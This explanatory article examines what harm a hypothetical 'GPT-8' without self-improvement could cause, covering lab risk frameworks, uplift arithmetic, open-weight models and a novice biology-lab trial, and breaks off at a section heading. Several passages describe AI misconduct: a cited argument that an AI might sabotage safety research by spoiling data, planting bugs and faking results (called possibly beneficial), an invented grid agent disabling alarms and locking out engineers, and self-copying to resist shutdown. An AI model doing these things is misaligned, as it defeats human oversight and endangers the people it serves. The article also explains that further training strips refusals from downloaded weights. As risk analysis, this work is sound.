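# Which capabilities would make a future large language model such as a hypothetical "GPT-8" dangerous if it could not improve itself

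## What "GPT-8 without self-improvement" means

"GPT-8 without self-improvement" is a thought experiment that asks what serious harm a language model could still do if it could not rewrite itself or build its successor. The model is assumed to be one or two generations beyond the best of late 2026 and far more capable than any of them. In the best-known accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), a machine makes itself smarter, uses the extra intelligence to make itself smarter again, and ends up beyond anyone's control. Removing this loop removes some of the danger, but how much remains depends a good deal on what counts as self-improvement.

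### Models, weights and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

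The model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. During training, an algorithm gives it a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. Over an enormous amount of text, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of them help it predict. Developers then train it further on tasks that can be scored, such as solving maths problems or fixing broken programs, and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand, and they are hard to identify by inspecting the weights.

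When training ends, the weights stop moving. Every customer gets the same numbers, and a conversation leaves no mark on them.

A model on its own can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This loop can run for hours, and it lets the model repair software or break into a server without any change to its weights.

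The "GPT-8" label comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who used it in 2025, the year his company released GPT-5. He and the physicist David Deutsch were discussing how anyone would recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches or beats people across most kinds of thinking. Altman imagined a GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join Einstein's gravity to quantum mechanics, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would settle the matter. The article questions whether it would, because a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. That distinction matters here because the thought experiment does not need a machine that is good at everything. It borrows only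 the number and predicts nothing about a product of that name.

The baseline for a GPT-8 also keeps changing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Claude Opus 5.5, on 9 November, that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November, and that Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Models of this class write and repair large programs, operate a computer through its screen and turn a folder of source files into a valuation workbook. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of computer use and, with tools, 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, though TecAdmin treats these figures as claims. The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5%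 of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted.

### What the hypothesis takes away and what it leaves

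People use "self-improvement" for at least four different things, and an argument about one of them easily slides into a conclusion about another.

| Sense of "self-improvement" | What happens | Can GPT-8 do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its own weights | The model starts a training run on itself, or edits the numbers directly | No |
| Rewriting its own code | The model alters the program that runs it so that it performs better | No |
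| Automating research | The model designs, runs and interprets the experiments that produce its successor | No |
| Running on more computers | The same weights run faster, or in more copies at once | Yes |

Under this hypothesis, GPT-8 can write code as a tool, such as a script to sort ten thousand files, but it cannot improve its planning by rewriting the loop that runs it. A large enough collection of its own scripts would start to blur this distinction. The sensible test is probably whether the gain carries over to tasks unrelated to the scripts.

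Letting GPT-8 run on more computers is the most permissive part of this definition. Each copy is no more capable than the original, but a thousand copies can do far more work, so a GPT-8 that can copy itself could still be dangerous. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib defines self-improvement more broadly, to include exact copying and faster hardware, though he calls the hardware route relatively limited and low in risk. He also warns that people who ran millions of copies of a human-level AI, and let them coordinate freely, might end up simulating a superintelligence.

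It also keeps its tools, the notes it writes to itself between sessions, and any upgrade that people make. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news report, counts twelve major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, which brought their total for the year to 44. At that pace, the makers of a real GPT-8 would probably replace it within months, which is consistent with the hypothesis as long as the model does not do the replacing itself.

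Three cases test where the boundary runs.

Lasting memory is the easiest case. In an interview transcript, The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), Altman describes opening a free ChatGPT account to see what it is like without his history and finding it really different, although the underlying model is the same. He expects everyone to keep using one fundamental model, with context added to make it behave as a person or a community wants. An agent can keep notes about its work in the same way. It can record that a method failed, then read the note a week later and avoid repeating the mistake. This is a kind of learning, and GPT-8 may do it. But a note helps only when it fits into the text the model reads at one time. TecAdmin lists that limit as a million tokens for Fable 5.2, which is about the length of several long novels. Notes can supply facts and tricks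 up to that limit, but they are a poor substitute for training when the model lacks the skill itself.

A model that writes training data for its successor is harder to classify. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (2024) by Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, Salib pointed out that developers may run short of text to train on, and that one leading remedy is to have existing models write more. A model could then help produce the next generation without being good at computer science. He was unsure this would work, since a model trained on GPT-4's output might just imitate GPT-4. The classification depends on who runs the process. If people request the text, filter it and launch the training run, they are making an upgrade, which the hypothesis allows. The model is automating research if it chooses what to write to make its successor stronger and starts the training itself.

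Copies of GPT-8 could also pool their experience. Ten thousand copies might work in ten thousand offices, and each night the developer might train on the records of what succeeded and give every copy the new weights. No copy has changed its own weights, but the whole population has improved, and if nobody looks at what changed, it has improved more or less by itself. This counts as an upgrade made by people only if people decide on each round and test the result before they release it. Nightly training that no one checks falls outside the hypothesis, whatever the developer calls it. Even with supervision, each round produces a different model, so safety tests run on the previous model no longer fully cover the new one.

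### Could a model this capable really be unable to improve AI?

An obvious objection is that a model far beyond those of 2026 would be very good at AI research, which consists largely of programming, running experiments and reading results. Altman defines superintelligence partly by this ability, as a system that does better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and also runs the company better than he does. The labs are also deliberately building models to help with frontier machine-learning research, as Salib told Rozenshtein and colleagues.

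The events of 2026 partly support the complaint. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The signs would be a superhuman research agent, or a full generation of model progress (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

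In July 2026 OpenAI reported that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement, but four months later GPT-6.2 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the finding from the self-improvement chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the November release. Astra is the first model at the High level that OpenAI has deployed outside the company. OpenAI used five tests. In the first, the model gets the code and logs of failed experiments from OpenAI's own research and must work out what went wrong. In the second, it must write a small program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In the third, called NanoGPT, it tries to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy. The fourth is to improve an already trained model within a fixed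 budget of time and computing, and the fifth is to build predictive models from competition data.

Astra's NanoGPT score is a huge jump over earlier models, according to thezvi. He thinks the tests give a good enough picture when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use, but not a great one by themselves.

So a GPT-8 that was no help at all with AI research would be odd. But OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement describes a model that assists with research, while runaway self-improvement falls under Critical, which OpenAI did not assign. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol, its smaller model from the same day, came within half a percentage point of Astra on one coding benchmark, and thezvi notes a very small gap between the two on a composite index of capability. OpenAI nonetheless rates Sol below High for self-improvement. The threshold may just have happened to fall between two similar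 models, but the ratings suggest that general capability and skill at AI research do not increase exactly together. The hypothesis of a GPT-8 that cannot improve itself requires some difference of that kind.

Limited computing power is one thing that might keep a capable model out of the self-improvement loop. An idea for a better model is worth little until somebody uses it in training, which requires chips that are already in demand. Altman pictures superintelligence as OpenAI letting an AI decide which experiments to run on its GPUs, the specialised chips that train models. In that picture, the AI makes better choices, but the number of chips stays the same. Similarly, he expects big advances in natural science to need new instruments and experiments, because "the real world is slow and messy."

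The NanoGPT test shows a weakness in this reply. It measures how much a model can speed up training, and faster training gets more out of the same chips. If gains on a small model always carried over to a large one, a shortage of chips would slow the self-improvement loop without stopping it, but they do not always carry over.

Developers can also choose to hold back. OpenAI's framework says that the company will halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. The company's stated worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did not stay reliably within its scope and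 authorisation, rather than that it could improve itself. Less than two months later, just before Anthropic's stock-market debut, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated High for self-improvement. A developer under that sort of pressure can pause, but it seems unwise to count on it to pause for long.

### Would an AI want a smarter successor?

Salib's own reply starts with what the AI would have to gain. The standard case for fearing AI rests on three premises. The first is that any level of ability can go with any goal. The second is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The third is that alignment, the task of giving a powerful system the goals its makers intend, is hard. Salib accepts all three and observes that they apply just as well when the maker is an AI. He writes of AIs that "fear" and "want" as shorthand for the claim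 that a capable goal-directed system would act as if it had such states.

He illustrates this with a paper clip-making machine, AI1, that is deciding whether to build a more capable machine, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its goal, and that goal rewards each machine for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and AI2 will be the stronger competitor. If AI1 instead retrains itself, or ties AI2 to exactly the same scoring function, the plan also fails, because training does not reliably make a system pursue what the scoring function rewards.

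Salib's evidence is an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a simple game. Each chest took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so gathering every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept gathering keys it could not use. Similarly, AI1 might have come to value bending metal into clips, and its improved version might come to value casting them. That would produce more paper clips, but it would be a disaster by AI1's standards. AI1 also cannot copy its real goals across, because they are spread over billions of weights that it cannot interpret any better than people can. Even an exact copy carries a risk. If the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copy is a rival because its "I" refers to itself and not to AI1.

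An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it saw all this in time, so Salib considers the order in which AIs might gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. If an AI recognises the risk first, it waits. If it learns to improve itself first and recognises the risk next, it improves itself for a while and then stops. If it solves alignment before it notices the risk, it has no reason to hold back. Salib argues that recognising the risk is easiest, because ordinary film-goers can do it, and that alignment is hardest, because aligned AIs are a rare subset of capable ones. He therefore expects AIs to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, and predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

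The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Salib grants that people might push capabilities up regardless. In a footnote, he also sets aside narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals, and he calls them a serious danger. Much of what OpenAI's tests measure looks closer to those systems than to the paper-clip machine. Someone gives a model a failed experiment, and the model debugs it without considering whether a successor would share its goals. Salib's remark that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research dates from May 2024 and is also out of date. His argument gives a reason why an AI acting for itself might leave its weights alone, but no reason why a company would.

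Salib's argument does apply to a GPT-8 that has escaped its developer's control. No research manager would be ordering upgrades, so the incentives he describes could influence what the model does. An AI with reason to avoid a stronger successor also has reason to stop people from building one. Salib suggests it might spoil researchers' data, plant bugs in their code, and produce false results that lead them down dead ends. A GPT-8 that never improved anything could do all of this. Salib considers such sabotage possibly good for humanity. OpenAI lists much the same behaviour as a hazard, in a passage of the system card that thezvi quotes, because altered evaluation results or unsuitable training data could weaken the safety of later models.

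### What the hypothesis is for

The evidence from November 2026 suggests that a real GPT-8 would speed up AI research considerably, and none of these replies shows that it couldn't. The hypothesis is still useful because it separates harms that need a runaway loop of self-improvement from those a model could cause with the abilities it has at release. This distinction matters because limits on automated AI research might prevent the first kind of harm but would do nothing about a model that can already help someone make a weapon.

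Salib thinks AI that never becomes superintelligent could still do damage on the scale of nuclear war or a pandemic. It could do this through hacking, deception or control of weapons, or people could use it for bioterrorism. He writes that if self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume, regulators should put more effort into these other risks.

In April 2025, OpenAI also split up three abilities that its framework had grouped under "Model Autonomy": improving itself, carrying out long operations without human direction, and copying itself and resisting shutdown. OpenAI explained that self-improvement calls for different tests and brings its own risk of a rapid acceleration in capabilities that people would struggle to track. Neither of the other two abilities, as OpenAI describes them, requires the model to become more capable.

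OpenAI's ratings support the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, while none reached High for self-improvement. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top of OpenAI's scale, and one level lower for self-improvement. The comparison is rough because levels in different fields don't measure a common quantity. Still, by OpenAI's own assessment, one of its models reached the highest level of concern in cybersecurity before any model it has released could run the self-improvement loop.

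## How a capability turns into harm

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for what it can do in cybersecurity with the right tools, but several other things have to go wrong before that capability hurts anyone.

### From an aim to an injury

Suppose a criminal gang wants to lock up a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. The gang supplies the harmful aim. It needs access to a model, through an ordinary account or by running a copy on its own machines, and the model must be able to find a way into the hospitals' network. The gang also needs resources that the model may not provide, such as rented servers and a way to collect the money without getting caught. Any safeguards from the developer must fail, and the hospitals must be unable to defend themselves. With patched software and recent backups, they could refuse to pay and restore their systems fairly quickly.

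If any of these conditions is missing, the attack fails, so a dangerous capability can exist for years without a disaster. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a coarser scheme with three parts: the source of the threat, the capability that enables it and the environment in which the model runs.

Resources matter far more in some fields than in others. OpenAI notes that building a nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. Even if GPT-8 worked out bomb design from first principles, a builder would still need the material and equipment. Attacking software requires little beyond computers and time, so a model can provide a much larger share of what an attacker lacks.

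The six conditions are not independent, because a capable model affects several at once, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If each had an even chance of holding, multiplying would give only a 1.6% chance that all six hold. But the model could talk an employee into handing over a password, or make attacks so easy that people who would never have bothered start trying. The hospital's software supplier can also use the same model to find the flaws first.

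Safeguards can fail together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers: closed test environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers each miss one harmful attempt in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. If a single trick beats all three, close to one in ten could.

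### Capability, propensity and uplift

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries and has suitable tools. Its propensity is what it tends to do without being asked or forced to. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

A model may recite a dangerous procedure perfectly and provide no uplift, because the same procedure is in a library book. It may help a beginner enormously but barely help an expert. A model that could break into almost any server may never do so unless someone tells it to. The thought experiment assumes that GPT-8 is enormously capable, but it does not specify the model's propensities or how much uplift it provides.

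Propensity matters most when nobody intended the harm. Suppose an electricity company lets GPT-8 control its network. If an employee with a grudge orders it to black out a city and it obeys, that is misuse. If it confuses two substations and cuts off the wrong one, that is an accident. But if the company tells it to keep the number of reported faults low, and it switches off the fault alarms and locks out the engineers who try to restore them, it is competently doing harm that nobody asked for.

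OpenAI once used much the same division in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the old version listed three risks: harmful instructions, execution errors and misaligned goals. The new version groups errors and misaligned goals as failures that originate with the model, and adds manipulation by third parties, which would cover a supplier's manual containing hidden commands for any agent that reads it. thezvi would list harmful instructions, execution errors, misaligned goals and third-party manipulation as four separate risks.

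Separating malicious users from misaligned models seems right, because they call for different safeguards. Against malicious users, OpenAI proposes refusals, monitoring of use and limiting access to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, its options include overseeing the model's actions and designing systems so that the model cannot take harmful ones. Checking the customer's identity would not stop the alarms from being disabled, since the electricity company is an honest customer.

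### Two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

The threshold for severe harm is far lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its risks of severe harm include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may use a different definition because it also reflects the company's own evolving practice.

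A cyberattack that killed 300 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would far exceed the Frontier Governance Framework's thresholds but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's. So the claim that a model poses no risk of severe harm could be true under one OpenAI document and false under the other. The phrase "single incident" also matters, because ten thousand frauds of $1 million each add up to $10 billion, but none of them comes near $1 billion.

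### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI puts a capability on the Preparedness Framework's main list, which it tracks most closely, if the risk the capability creates meets five criteria. The size of the harm is not enough on its own. For example, the criteria would leave out the harm if GPT-8 let criminals run patient, personalised scams on 50 million people, who lost an average of $5,000 each over five years, or $250 billion in total.

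| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The invented fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm | Passes, since fraudsters already work this way on a smaller scale |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Probably passes, since testers could measure how often the model wins a volunteer's trust |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Passes |
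| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using tools from about 2021 | Passes, since no gang could have hired so many skilled talkers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the damage at once, or no feasible measure can repair it | Fails, since losses build up slowly and banks can block or refund payments |

A GPT-8 could therefore do as much economic damage as a catastrophic cyberattack through a capability that never qualifies for the closest tracking.

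The fifth criterion is reasonable because a harm that builds slowly gives people time to notice it and respond, while an attack that does all its damage in a day has to be prevented in advance. But the criterion depends on whether a remedy is feasible, and feasible remedies often arrive late or not at all. Banks, for example, might take four years to agree on who pays for refunds. Withdrawing the model is another obvious remedy, but it is impossible once the weights are public.

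A slow harm can still qualify if nobody could repair it. OpenAI uses this route for AI self-improvement, which it calls potentially irremediable.

Persuasion is the disputed case. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria, without specifying which one it failed, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation at severe scale to its own framework. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, though it describes its approach there as exploratory. The company has evidently decided that persuasion could do serious damage, but it handles the risk outside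 the system that can stop a release because of a model's capabilities.

### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up unprecedented new pathways. A model that let ten times as many gangs carry out a familiar kind of attack would fit the general description of High. Critical implies a new kind of threat, such as an attack that no group had known how to carry out.

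OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm from inside the company before its release. Both ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards, so a Critical model with excellent safeguards may be safer to release than a High model with poor ones.

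In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra the company's first Critical designation, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definitions of such levels may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework that August, as its models approached or crossed thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023.

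### Uplift in numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the effect of uplift and safeguards easier to see. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a terrible attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years on average.

Suppose a model makes each of the 100 attempters five times as likely to succeed, which raises the rate to 0.5 successes a year, or one every two years. The developer then adds safeguards that stop 90 of them from getting the model's help. Those 90 contribute 90 × 0.001 = 0.09 successes a year, and the ten who get past the safeguards contribute 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The total is 0.14 a year, or about one success every seven years.

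If *N* people try to cause harm each year, each has a chance *p* of succeeding without the model. The model's help multiplies that chance by *u*, but safeguards deny that help to a share *b* of them. The expected number of successes per year is therefore *N* × *p* × (*b* + *u*(1 − *b*)).

| Invented case | Successes a year | Average wait | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10 | 10 years | 39% |
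| Model without safeguards | 0.50 | 2 years | 92% |
| Safeguards stop a random 90% | 0.14 | about 7 years | 50% |
| Safeguards stop everyone except the most skilled 10% | 0.30 | about 3 years | 78% |

Safeguards that stop 90% of attempters remove 90% of the risk that the model added, but there are still 40% more successful attacks than before the model.

The last row of the table shows a more worrying case, in which the ten most skilled people account for half of the unaided successes, with a 0.5% chance each, and are also the ten who get past the safeguards. The model raises their chance to 2.5%, so they produce 0.25 successes a year, and the other 90 people add 0.05. The block rate is unchanged, but the total risk has more than doubled. This case seems fairly realistic, since someone who is good at planning an attack may also be good at disguising a request.

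The example also holds the number of attempts fixed. If the model's availability doubled the attempts to 200 a year, every rate with the model would double too.

### Compared with what?

Fivefold uplift means a success rate five times that achieved with some baseline set of tools, so the figure depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares frontier AI with the tools of about 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. A fixed baseline makes a gradual rise visible. If each new generation makes attackers 1.5 times as effective as the last one did, they will be about five times as effective after four generations (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Tests that compare each model only with its predecessor would show a modest increase each time.

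Today's internet is an easier baseline to use in an experiment because testers can give one group of volunteers a search engine and another group a search engine plus the model. But AI-written answers now appear in ordinary searches, so the comparison group gets some of the help the experiment is supposed to measure. The measured uplift could therefore fall from year to year even if the danger rose.

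Rival models are the third candidate, and they bring in the debate over marginal risk, which is the additional risk a release creates given what is already available. If a competitor offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, and everyone OpenAI turns away goes to that competitor, OpenAI's safeguards inconvenience honest users without lowering the hypothetical attack rate of 0.5 a year.

OpenAI's framework allows for this reasoning. It lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the policy more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already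 released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy had ruled out anything above medium risk.

Those conditions offer some protection, but a company under commercial pressure decides whether it has met them. It is also very easy to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The assumption that every blocked user switches to the rival model is too strong, because some will not know about it, lack the skill to run it, or give up after a few refusals. A second supplier therefore usually adds some risk, even when the first has already caused most of the harm.

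Comparing a model with its rivals also creates a collective problem. Five developers could each observe, correctly, that the other four already offer similar help and that a fifth source changes little. If all five release their models for that reason, the world gets the full fivefold uplift even though no single release is to blame. Comparing with rivals is reasonable for a company asking what its own decision will change, but the 2021 baseline is much better for a government asking how much danger AI has added.

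### What open-weight models do to safeguards

The rival in this argument is often an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough, and the uncertainty ranges for individual models can overlap, as they do for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026 that scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later and which scored 158.2.

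An earlier Epoch AI estimate put open-weight models three months behind the strongest models. The lag in a dangerous field can differ from the lag in general ability. For cyber capabilities, it is roughly four to seven months, depending on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 narrow cyber tasks with five attempts at each, and found that it performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it.

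The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that helps everyone can cause more harm than a stronger one that refuses to help most attackers. However, these results come from test tasks and do not measure how many attacks GLM-5.2 would make possible.

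GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but that it may resist manipulation by prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. These safeguards make little difference to a determined attacker, because people who run a model on their own machines can get around them, however robust they are. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that they can also train it further for a particular task. Refusals are learned behavior stored in the weights, so more training can weaken or remove them. Filters and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to an attacker who runs downloaded weights elsewhere.

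A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the chance to correct a mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come first, and the developer could then withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights from thousands of private computers, so the remaining option is to delay publishing them. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would hold back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

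Safeguards on a closed GPT-8 may protect people for a limited time. In the invented example, they lower the rate of successful attacks from 0.5 a year to 0.14. If an open-weight model with the same uplift appears after four months and every attacker switches to it, the safeguards will have prevented 0.12 attacks on average, or 0.21 if it appears after seven months. The delay helps more if defenders use it. A software company with early access to GPT-8 can repair many of the flaws it finds within four months. But a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment, or a population with no vaccine against a new virus, may be just as exposed when the open-weight model arrives.

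## Help with biological and chemical weapons

A new virus with no vaccine is the worst case in this field, but a model can be dangerous well before it could help anyone create one. Most experiments so far have tested only whether a model can enable a beginner to reproduce an existing agent.

### What kind of help

A model can tutor a novice with an undergraduate science degree through a known method by explaining the steps, finding mistakes and suggesting what to try next. It can also help experts develop a new biological or chemical agent, where no established method exists and the model has to contribute ideas and judgement. Or engineers can connect it to laboratory equipment and let it run the whole cycle of designing, building and testing, with nobody at the bench.

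OpenAI and Anthropic draw their thresholds along roughly these lines. "CB" in Anthropic's labels stands for chemical and biological.

| Ability | OpenAI's threshold | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring a novice who wants to make a known agent | High: meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, for anyone with basic relevant training | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in getting and using weapons with catastrophic potential |
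| Collaborating with experts on a new agent | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat | CB-2: the model replaces one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Operating the laboratory cycle | Critical: the model, connected to equipment, completes the cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 names this ability |

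OpenAI expects a model at High to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. It expects a model at Critical to make a new threat possible. It compares this threat to a Class A agent, the category that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reserves for agents that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect, and estimates that it could cause millions of deaths. Health authorities may already have tests, drugs and a vaccine for a known disease, but for a new one they would have to develop them while people were dying.

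As an invented example, suppose attackers using a known agent succeed once every ten years and kill 1,000 people each time, an average of 100 deaths a year. A model that tutors them so that they succeed five times as often raises the average to 500. Suppose another model helps experts create a new agent that is used in only one attack every thousand years, but that attack kills five million people. That averages 5,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as with the tutor, even though about nine centuries in ten would pass without such an attack.

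A model that operates a laboratory could increase the number of attacks and their size. A group would no longer need to recruit skilled people, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, so more groups could try. The model could also make and test one candidate agent after another, which would improve the odds of finding one more harmful than those already known.

This applies less to chemical weapons, because a poison does not spread from one victim to the next. For similar reasons, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

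### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on tutoring by language models, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

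The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

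Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to support any conclusion. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were each reached by more people with models than without.

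Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

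The trial would almost certainly have shown a fivefold or tenfold improvement for the average novice, but it could not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the actual rates were far lower. At the actual rates, they calculated, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Taken alone, the comparison of four completions with five is compatible with models raising the success rate by a factor of up to 2.6, from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%.

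The danger may come from a rare novice rather than the average one. If a model's help could make one beginner in 200 competent, a trial of 77 beginners would probably not include such a person.

The conditions were also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy anything, hide their work or combine the separate steps into one project, as an attacker would. But they worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, which is less time than a patient group would have.

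### Why the written tests came out so differently

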